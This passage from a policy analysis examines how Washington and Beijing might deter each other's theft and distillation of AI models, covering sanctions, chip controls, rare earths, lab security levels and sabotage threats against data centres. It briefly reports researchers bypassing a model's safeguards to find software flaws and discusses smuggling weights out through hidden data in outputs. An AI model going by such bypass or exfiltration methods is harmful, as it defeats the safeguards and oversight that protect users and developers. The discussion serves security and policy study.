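Withholding Chinese models would give Beijing fairly little leverage over the United States, whose labs have better ones, though it would affect American start-ups that rely on cheap Chinese models. It would also be difficult to target particular countries. The ministry can refuse one foreign buyer a licence and grant it to another, but once weights are on a public website, Americans can download them as easily as anyone else. To deny them to Americans, Beijing would have to deny them to the developing countries it is courting, or supply those countries privately and hope that nobody passed the files on.

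If Beijing did use its export controls to stop labs from publishing frontier models, it would also give the United States more to steal in retaliation. A finished model that a lab could not publish would be worth stealing for months instead of days. Washington could not count on this lasting, though, because a Chinese government that planned to steal from American labs could first let its own labs publish the models they had been withholding. China would lose exclusive access to those models, but it would gain some goodwill and leave American spies with less to take in return.

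### Export controls and fear of spies

Export controls bind only people who obey Chinese law, so a catalogue of this kind would do little to stop American hackers even if Beijing banned the export of every item in it. A government worried mainly about foreign spies would be more likely to order labs to store unreleased weights on isolated machines, or to demand that Washington stop hacking Chinese AI companies.

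The commerce ministry justified the AI controls mostly by the risk of misuse. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious software to attack power grids, defence systems or government networks, and spoke of keeping AI under human control. Yuyuan Tantian comes closer to discussing theft when it mentions the illegal transfer of core technology. But it pairs this with sensitive technology leaving under the cover of business cooperation, and describes regulators identifying dangerous transfers in global commercial networks, so it seems more concerned with cases like Manus than with break-ins.

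There is strong evidence that Beijing wants the power to withhold future models, but the evidence that it fears American theft of them comes largely from one source's account of the summer meetings. Beijing might both withhold models that are good at hacking and fear their theft. Moonshot chose to keep private a version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it published. The proposed ban on AI that writes and mutates malicious software might one day require companies to withhold such models, depending on how broadly the ministry interprets it. China would then have a real reason to fear that American spies would steal them. However, both governments would class that theft as national security espionage, which the 2015 pledge did not cover.

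## Sanctions, chips and trade as substitute leverage

In the formal model, an outside penalty can make up for China's missing hostages if it is large enough, about 8.7 per period in the earlier example. Only penalties that China incurs because of theft count towards that figure. If Washington stops Chinese labs from buying the best American chips whether or not they steal, the ban hurts China a great deal, but stealing brings no further penalty.

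A useful penalty is therefore one that Washington imposes for theft alone, can lift when the theft stops, and is not already using in another dispute. By December 2026, Washington had imposed one such penalty for AI theft, on a start-up and its investors.

### Financial sanctions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the broadest threat on July 21, 2026, in a Fox Business interview days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He said the administration could impose sanctions if it found foreign models "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

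The State Department reads the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 as requiring sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The United States first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian man and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

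The first Chinese AI case came on October 19, when the State Department sanctioned five entities. They were Zhisuan, the start-up founded by former Google engineer Linwei Ding; MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake; and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, lists the penalties in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They include a freeze on property, a ban on almost all transactions except imports of goods, and a ban on significant American investment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that companies have until January 19, 2027 to wind down certain dealings.

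The sanctions do not depend on a criminal conviction, which mattered in Ding's case. According to an Associated Press story, ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges after the jury's verdict and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing.

These sanctions punish only theft, and Washington could lift them. But they do China very little harm, because neither Zhisuan nor MiraclePlus is a leading AI developer. The same penalties would hurt Moonshot much more, since Chinese labs increasingly depend on foreign customers. They would also hurt Alibaba, but Washington might hesitate because they would harm American investors who hold the company's New York-listed shares.

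Using the act against distillation also faces a legal obstacle. Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential documents, which are plainly trade secrets, but whether millions of chatbot answers amount to a trade secret is an open question. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* therefore recommends against leading with the act.

### The Entity List

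The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. Officials normally review applications with a presumption of denial. To list an organisation, they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests, according to Just Security. They could easily list a company for theft, but also for many other reasons.

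Z.ai shows the problem this creates. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The September 2026 advisory alleged that Z.ai was distilling American models by mid-2026, and the company went on to publish GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but it gave the company no particular reason to avoid theft, and Washington can't threaten to list it again.

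DeepSeek was still off the list in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved the additions but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Washington can still use the threat of a listing as leverage, but it seems to have waited for the sake of relations in general, and there is no sign that DeepSeek or Beijing promised anything about theft in return.

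In November Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Southeast Asia to its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026) reports that one of the seven is Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, and that Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Anthropic had accused Alibaba-linked operators of the largest distillation campaign it had found, but Commerce listed Apex over chips. Ending any distillation would therefore give Commerce no reason to remove Apex from the list.

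Listing a lab would cost American companies some sales, though Just Security expects little immediate disruption. A listed lab can still rent computing power through intermediaries or train in Southeast Asia, and some listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

### A phased plan for sanctions

Just Security sets out a plan to raise the pressure in three stages.

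1. Commerce would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. They would lose the easier access to certain American chips that Washington allowed in January 2026.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the foreign taking of American AI capabilities. A new sanctions order could bar American cloud companies from supplying training capacity to the listed labs. It could also freeze the assets of the engineers, executives and account resellers behind particular campaigns. Two further lists, on companies with military or surveillance links, would restrict the labs' access to American investors and government contracts.
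3. If the labs still did not stop, the Treasury would freeze their assets and ban dealings with them. Foreign cloud companies that kept serving them could face sanctions too.

At each stage, Washington would say what the labs had to do to reduce the pressure, such as verifiably ending the campaigns and dismantling the false accounts. This makes the plan much better suited to a no-theft understanding than most existing measures, because a lab that complied would avoid the next penalty and might have the previous one lifted.

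The second stage revives an idea from 2015, when a threat to freeze the assets of companies that gained from hacking helped produce the Obama–Xi pledge. The order behind that threat still exists and might cover distillation, but Just Security argues that a new one would send a clearer message and allow penalties short of a full freeze.

The lists of military-linked companies fit the plan poorly because Washington would have to justify a listing by the company's military or surveillance business, which might continue after the theft had stopped. Officials would then have to either keep the penalty or abandon their stated reason for it.

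### Fedasiuk's four steps

Fedasiuk's proposal emphasizes proof more. He wants CAISI or an equivalent independent body to learn to verify distillation attacks and distinguish them from training on public data. Washington would then sanction labs that used fraud to extract American models' capabilities, but not labs that merely built good models or distilled ones whose makers permit it. Fedasiuk would also put the middlemen who supply accounts on the Entity List, as Commerce already does with companies that reroute restricted goods.

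The other two steps concern competition more than theft. American AI services would have to disclose which base models they use and where they process customers' data. Washington would also support American open-weight models, for example by giving their developers computing time and having the Pentagon commit in advance to buying services built on them. A national research computing scheme that could provide this computing time would cost an estimated $2.6 billion over six years, excluding any extra money for open models. Good American alternatives would reduce Chinese labs' sales whether or not the labs stole, so they would not deter theft.

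Fedasiuk concedes that sanctions can't recall weights that are already public, and that a determined lab could hide behind resellers in third countries. He expects sanctions to make distillation slower, more expensive and smaller in scale. In the formal model, such sanctions lower China's gain from theft as well as adding a penalty.

Independent verification would also help to meet Schelling's condition that a threat must spare those who comply.

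### What technology companies object to

American technology companies disagree about sanctions partly because they earn money in different ways. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the models being distilled. Nvidia sells chips to people who run any model, including Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. The day after Bessent's threat, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* that Huang thought the alarm was backwards. The investor Bill Gurley argued that licensing and containing open models would betray free-market principles.

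Most of these objections are to losing Chinese models, not to punishing fraud. Sanctions on Moonshot's executives would leave Kimi's published weights available. But if Washington imposed a full freeze, companies could lose Moonshot's paid service and its next release. American start-ups that urged Washington to preserve access to Chinese models therefore have a reason to oppose the later stages of the Just Security plan, even if they dislike distillation as much as Anthropic does.

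The dispute also covers closed labs' own security. Fedasiuk calls their APIs "embarrassingly porous" and argues that companies wanting the state's protection should first vet their customers properly. Sanctions shift some of the cost of that vetting from the labs to taxpayers and other American companies.

### Bills against distillation

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would make foreign extraction of American models grounds for sanctions and export controls, and would create a public list of attackers. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (何映辰, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese outlet, says the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reported that the full House had passed it. The bill was apparently not yet law on November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student article,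 urged the federal government to pass it.

As 何映辰 explains, critics think the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can change whenever it likes. An American lab could forbid a common research practice and report a Chinese university for it the next day. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. They also want protection for open-source work and safety research.

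A narrower bill would be a more effective threat, because Beijing could see what Chinese companies had to stop doing. It would also burden American researchers less.

Another bipartisan bill, from October, would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence. A sponsor complained that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Better defences might reduce that reward, but they would impose no penalty that Washington could later lift.

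### Bans on Chinese models

Washington has banned one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from a small part of the American market. On October 20, the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) adds that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, and that agencies can request exceptions. The order is based on a 2018 law on the security of government suppliers.

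The order does little harm to DeepSeek because it does not stop American companies or individuals from using the models, though agencies that used them have to replace them. More importantly, the stated reasons are unrelated to theft. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they include sending data to servers in China and the possibility of malware. Both concerns would remain if DeepSeek stopped querying American models, so officials could not honestly lift the ban as a reward for restraint.

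A nationwide ban on Chinese models would hurt both sides more. Chinese labs would lose paying American customers, but American start-ups would lose cheap models they can adapt, and the ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the software. Open release therefore leaves Washington with less to steal from Chinese labs, and it also means that one of the penalties Washington could use instead would harm American companies. Some lawmakers prefer persuasion, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

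### Conditions on chip sales

Restricting access to chips is probably the most powerful penalty available. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent, according to October 2025 Federal Reserve figures cited by Just Security. China's labs still train their best models largely on foreign hardware.

For most of the past four years, Washington has restricted the best chips regardless of whether China stole AI technology, so it has already imposed much of this penalty. A Chinese official considering a theft in 2025 could reasonably have thought that China would be denied the chips either way.

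The January 2026 rule gave Washington chip sales that it could threaten to withhold. Officials had previously denied licences by default for sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to Chinese commercial buyers, but they now consider each application separately. In principle, Commerce could approve sales to labs that did not steal and refuse the rest, although it has not tied the policy to theft. The first stage of the Just Security plan would cover only the refusals, by cutting off the accused labs. Steady approvals for labs that do not steal matter just as much, because a lab that expects a refusal anyway has no chip access to lose by stealing.

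Chip sales are an awkward way to reward China for not stealing. Each sale gives a rival more computing power, though Nvidia would lose income if the sale were refused. Chips also make stolen weights and training methods more useful, so selling them to China would increase its gain from stealing.

In November Washington tightened chip controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that supplying advanced chips now requires a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with computing above a threshold of roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centres already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require a licence, unless the buyer is American.

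BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible, says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions, and doesn't mention theft. The rule also abolished an export category for AI model weights that was created in January 2025 but never enforced. That category would have done little to stop a hacker, but it might have given prosecutors another charge against companies that handled stolen weights.

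Using chip access as leverage in several disputes weakens that leverage in each one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that access to American chips is worth 12 per period to China, more than the 8.7 needed to deter theft. If China expects to lose that access half the time anyway, because of smuggling or military disputes, theft puts only 6 at risk, which is too little to deter it.

| Tool | Used over AI theft by December 2026? | Can Washington tie it to theft alone? | Can Washington lift it as a reward? | Already spent on other disputes? |
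|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property sanctions | Yes, in October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New sanctions order | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entity List | Apparently not | Yes, but it has other uses | Yes | Heavily |
| Anti-distillation bill | No | Yes, if Congress narrows it | Depends on the final text | No |
| Bans on Chinese models | No | Not on current grounds | Hardly | Yes |
| Case-by-case chip licences | No | Yes, but it has not done so | Yes | Partly |
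| Standing chip bans | No | No | Only by relaxing them | Yes |

The penalties best suited to theft have so far been imposed on small companies, while the US government has already used much of its leverage over chips for other aims. A new sanctions order could be severe and specific, but China could retaliate, which is probably the main reason for caution.

### Rare earths and the truce

China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. On October 9, 2025, its commerce ministry and customs agency issued seven announcements tightening export controls across the rare earth industry, according to Dia of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. Ten days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

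Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and agreed a truce. China paused the October controls until November 10, 2026, and Washington paused the Affiliates Rule for the same period. China kept its April 2025 controls on several rare earths but agreed to make licences easier to get. It also suspended measures against five of the parties on its main sanctions list (WilmerHale, *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, 2026).

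That sanctions list gives China much less leverage than rare earths do. China has used it mostly against defence companies that sell no civilian products in China and against human rights advocates. It added 39 names in 2025, down from 113 in 2024. The best American AI labs also have little business in China to lose. Just Security therefore treats minerals as the more serious threat, citing research that the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little protection against a long cutoff.

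That threat remains after the end date because China can reimpose controls whenever it chooses. On October 20, 2026, Beijing was still treating the leaders' agreement as in effect. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the commerce ministry condemned the DeepSeek order and the Ding sanctions but asked Washington to honour the two leaders' consensus and use the new AI dialogue. The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" but did not mention rare earths.

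China's response to an earlier American measure was similarly limited and did not use its strongest leverage. On June 8 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China announced restrictions on 56 American entities, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* reports that the measure for 46 of them concerned government purchasing and did not apply to American-owned businesses inside China.

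### Chips and rare earths as mutual hostages

The United States and China can already damage each other's industries to some extent. American manufacturers need Chinese minerals and Chinese labs want American chips, and under the Busan truce each government suspended a measure that hurt the other. The threat of retaliation backs this bargain, which doesn't depend on either side having secrets to steal.

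But the truce protects trade, and neither government has publicly made it depend on AI theft. China can therefore let its companies distill American models without breaking the truce, while a severe American penalty for distillation might break it. The threat to trade may deter Washington from punishing theft more than it deters China from committing it. Washington's decision in June to keep DeepSeek off the Entity List fits that interpretation, although it may have wanted to avoid friction with Beijing for reasons other than rare earths.

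American threats can still be rational even if China would retaliate. In the earlier example, the United States lost 12 per period to Chinese theft and could stop it with a sanction that cost 5 once. If a rare earth cutoff added 20 to that one-time cost, the sanction would still save more than it cost within about three periods. Whether the theft would stop is harder to judge. Washington would know within weeks how much harm a mineral shortage was doing, but could take years to learn whether Chinese spies had given up.

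The two governments could explicitly link the truce to theft, which would let China weigh chips and trade against stolen AI models. In the formal models, this linkage works only if the trade bargain is stronger than it needs to be, which is doubtful when the truce needs repeated attention from both presidents. The linkage could cover only proven, large-scale theft and carry a fixed, temporary penalty, to limit the damage from a mistaken accusation.

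America's leverage from chips and China's leverage from rare earths will also weaken. Huawei's chips may improve, and companies in the United States and allied countries may build their own rare earth processing. If one country becomes self-sufficient sooner, the other will lose its ability to retaliate, and the two will again have unequal amounts to lose.

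## Security, sabotage threats and shared dangers as other routes to restraint

Trade and financial penalties come after a theft, and they work only if Beijing believes Washington will impose them despite the harm to the United States. American labs can make theft harder whatever Beijing believes or agrees to. The two governments might also hold back because each could damage the other's data centres, or because both fear what criminals would do with a stolen model.

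### Making weights harder to steal

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for labs that hold valuable weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises:

| Level | Attacks the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders |
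| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the leading cyber powers |

The levels rest largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and rated how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for each class of attacker. The specialists agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about the most capable states, so the levels that matter most against China are the least certain.

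The two best-known American labs appear to be well short of those levels. In security reviews reported by the Financial Times on December 4, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both placed at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. That level is enough to stop most criminals but not a determined government. The sources are anonymous, but the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives leading labs in general a similar rating. It also says that outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access, which shows that a lab's security is limited by that of the suppliers it lets in.

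Labs' main defences are to give fewer people access to the weights, keep the weights on isolated machines, vet staff more thoroughly and limit how much data can leave. Vetting matters because governments recruit insiders and place people in remote jobs under false identities. *AI Security Priorities* judges that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are inadequate against these tactics.

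Limits on outgoing data work because weight files are so large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the lab lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave unchecked, a thief would need about five and a half years to smuggle out a copy, and the model would be obsolete long before then. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's outputs for hidden data, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

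Imperfect security can deter China from stealing if China also has something to lose, even if that loss wouldn't be enough on its own. In the earlier example, China gained 10 from each theft and had 2.4 to lose, so it stole. If American labs stopped four attempts in five, China's average gain would fall to 2, just below its loss of 2.16 after discounting. China would then refrain, provided Washington answered failed attempts the same way as successful ones.

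If China had nothing to lose, security could deter theft only by making attempts cost more, on average, than they brought in. That is difficult against a state that already employs hackers and owns their tools, because one more attempt costs it little. The attacker can also keep trying. If a lab has an 80 percent chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, it has an 89 percent chance of losing its weights to at least one of them.

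Research secrets are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's security levels to such secrets and identifies 44 ways to steal one. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect a method that fits into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole of a valuable method. Preventing theft by the most capable states could also require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government help.

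Tighter security would slow research, which is the strongest objection to relying on security alone. Raschka estimates that Chinese labs lag by about three months, so stealing the best public American model would advance them by about that much. If tighter security delayed every American model by three months, it would shrink the American lead as much as the theft would. Tighter security seems easier to justify for unreleased models and for methods that stay useful for years.

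Securing weights also does little to prevent distillation, because labs earn money by letting the public query their models and so cannot isolate a commercial model completely. And if Chinese labs also followed RAND's advice, the American threat to steal from them in return would weaken further.

### The June order on Fable and Mythos

Access to American models is another possible source of leverage. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off that access, though for a reason unrelated to punishing theft.

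On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

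Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain Anthropic's models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software.

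Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns.

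The US government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies but kept Fable blocked (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique and had agreed to look for security risks and tell the government about malicious activity. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

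The order shows that Washington can withdraw a closed model worldwide in an evening, whereas Beijing cannot recall Kimi weights that people have already downloaded. But Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies had no lawful access to lose. The order mostly hurt Anthropic and customers in the United States and friendly countries.

Washington would have to grant Chinese companies some access to American models before it could use that access as leverage. It could let approved companies buy access to Claude or ChatGPT on condition that they did not steal or distill American models. Access would be a better reward than chips in one respect, because a lab can close an account immediately if relations break down and reopen it later, whereas a buyer would keep any chips it already had.

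Washington would have good reasons to refuse. Lawful accounts would give Chinese labs more chances to distill the models and Chinese hackers more chances to misuse them. The leverage would also be limited, since a company that lost access to Claude could switch to a Chinese model only about three months behind, or go back to the resellers.

The June order may even have weakened this kind of leverage. Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model without warning, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. To avoid that risk, a company can download Chinese weights instead. Better identity checks would allow narrower orders in future. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

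### Threats against data centres

Chinese labs can publish their weights, but they still need data centers to train the next model and serve customers. An American threat against those data centers might therefore remain effective even after the weights are public.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage already restrains the leading AI powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. In their view, if one state seemed close to gaining lasting dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project. Since each state expects this, none should try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

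The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, and might then secretly corrupt its training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the building. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states make clear what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and share more information, perhaps through inspections.

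Data centres are in some ways good targets for a deterrent threat. China has much less high-end computing capacity than the United States, and American chip controls make it hard for China to replace any machines it loses. The United States has more data centres to lose, but it could also replace them more easily.

Open release still protects China a little. If an attack disabled Moonshot's servers, other companies could keep running the published Kimi models, whereas Claude would become unavailable if Anthropic and its cloud partners lost their servers. Washington would also have to attack machines in friendly countries to disable the hardware that Chinese labs use abroad.

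A larger difficulty is that *Superintelligence Strategy* is about bids for dominance, and theft is a much smaller offence. A president's threat to bomb a data centre might be credible if the aim were to stop a rival from gaining permanent military superiority, but hardly anyone would believe it over a stolen file. Secretly sabotaging a training run would be more proportionate, but secret punishment is a poor deterrent. If Moonshot's engineers blamed a failed run on a software fault, neither they nor Beijing would connect it with the theft.

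The threat of sabotage might reduce the gain from theft rather than punish it. If Chinese leaders wanted American weights mainly as a short cut to dominance, and expected Washington to disable any project that came close, the weights would be worth less to them. The threat would not discourage ordinary commercial theft, because a stolen coding model can earn money without alarming anyone.

Critics doubt that states could see enough for the standoff to work. Jason Ross Arnold's 2025 article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that governments watching visible signs such as chips and data centres may miss an advance in methods. Theft makes this worse, because a lab that steals a better method can jump ahead without building anything new that satellites could photograph.

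Escalation is the other main worry. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, also from 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned of this risk and questioned whether an attacker could be confident of disabling a rival's project. The victim might not know whether an attack on its power supply was a limited warning or the start of a war. Many data centres also serve banks and hospitals, so even a limited attack could do damage far beyond AI.

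The proposal also conflicts with a promise not to steal. To judge how close Anthropic was to a dangerous breakthrough, Chinese spies would need to get inside its systems, where they might also be able to copy its weights and methods. Anthropic could not tell from the intrusion alone whether they meant to monitor its progress or steal its work. Stronger security would prevent both, and China might then assume that a dangerous breakthrough was close. Inspections could solve part of the problem if inspectors could measure a project's size and progress without seeing how it worked.

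### Models that leak after a theft

An agency that steals a model may not be able to keep it to itself, because an officer could sell a copy or criminals could break in and take one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen closed weights would pose similar risks to open weights, possibly without any of the mitigations. The agency would also lack the legal and commercial reasons that companies have to deploy a model safely.

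RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak was a known theft by a state, but both show that a developer can lose control of a copy after giving it to other people.

A leaked model that could help someone attack banks or make a biological weapon would endanger China as well as the United States, so China has a reason for restraint even without the threat of American retaliation. In the earlier example, suppose each theft carries a 10 percent chance of a leak. With 2.4 to lose from American theft, China would refrain only if the harm to it from a leak were at least 78. With nothing to lose from American theft, the harm would have to be at least 100. These thresholds are about eight to ten times what China gains from a theft, which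 seems high for a model that writes software but might be low for one that could help start a pandemic.

Beijing's reported fear of Mythos and its proposed export controls suggest that it worries about the misuse of powerful models. But fear of a leak is a reason to guard a stolen model closely, and an intelligence service will usually believe that it can. Fear of Mythos might even lead Beijing to steal the model to learn how to defend against it. Since Beijing still lets its labs publish strong models, shared fear would probably deter it only from stealing models much more capable than those.

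### The 2026 talks

The two governments have begun to discuss shared dangers. In July, Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, described the coming dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing more than easing, because both governments were tightening their control over advanced AI. The September summit produced an announcement of an AI dialogue and a channel for handling incidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control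 of military SI...*, that agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

None of these statements, as reported, mentions theft. Theft could have come up in private, as distillation did in Chengdu in July, and China's commerce ministry gave Washington a chance to raise the issue in October when it asked Washington to use the AI dialogue. But neither government has publicly said that stolen weights or distillation belong on the agenda, and guardrails on how states use AI would not prohibit them from stealing it.

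The incident channel could still help a no-theft understanding last. If an American model appeared on a criminal website, Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility and offer evidence before Washington retaliated. The 2015 pledge came with a hotline for a similar purpose.

The channel would work less well if Beijing had stolen the model and then lost control of it. A prompt warning would help both countries contain the damage, but it would also reveal the theft. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that either side may report a dangerous model without explaining how it learned of it. This would protect the public, though it would also make theft slightly less risky.

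### Opening American models or closing Chinese ones

The two countries would be more equally exposed to theft if American labs published more of their models or Chinese labs published fewer. These changes would have opposite effects on the danger of misuse.

If American labs published their best weights, China would have no reason to steal them. Beijing might then find it easier to keep a promise not to steal the remaining secrets. Suppose its gain from theft fell from 10 to 2 while its potential loss stayed at 2.4. Restraint would then be China's better choice, because the discounted loss of 2.16 is greater than the gain of 2. But the United States would give up exclusive control of its weights and the income that pays for the next model.

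American companies would give up much less by publishing older models. Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so keeping an American model with similar abilities closed protects little. Publishing such models could win back some of the developers who now build on Chinese ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and argues against restricting American open releases. But publishing older models would hardly affect theft, because spies would still want the newest ones.

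If Chinese labs closed their best models, American spies would have more to threaten, but they would also have a new temptation to steal them. Beijing is unlikely to give up its labs' foreign customers just to make itself easier to deter.

The effect on misuse depends on who lacks other ways to get a similar model. Commey compares state-level attackers, defenders such as maintainers of widely used software, and opportunistic criminals. The table uses the baseline rates in Commey's model, which are assumed rather than measured, and treats criminals as having no substitute.

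| Group | Chance of having a substitute within a year if the lab withholds the model | Chance that release gives the group something new at that point |
|---|---|---|
| State-level attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic criminals | About 0 | About 100% |

On these figures, publishing an American model would add most to the abilities of criminals and least to those of the states that might have stolen it. Defenders would gain too, and Commey finds that whether release is the better policy depends on how much damage each group could do and how much the defenders could prevent.

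Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them, and licences do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this. If Beijing closed future models, this would have a limited effect, since criminals would keep the copies they already had. Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide how openly to release each model based on evidence of its safety, so that only harmless models stay open.

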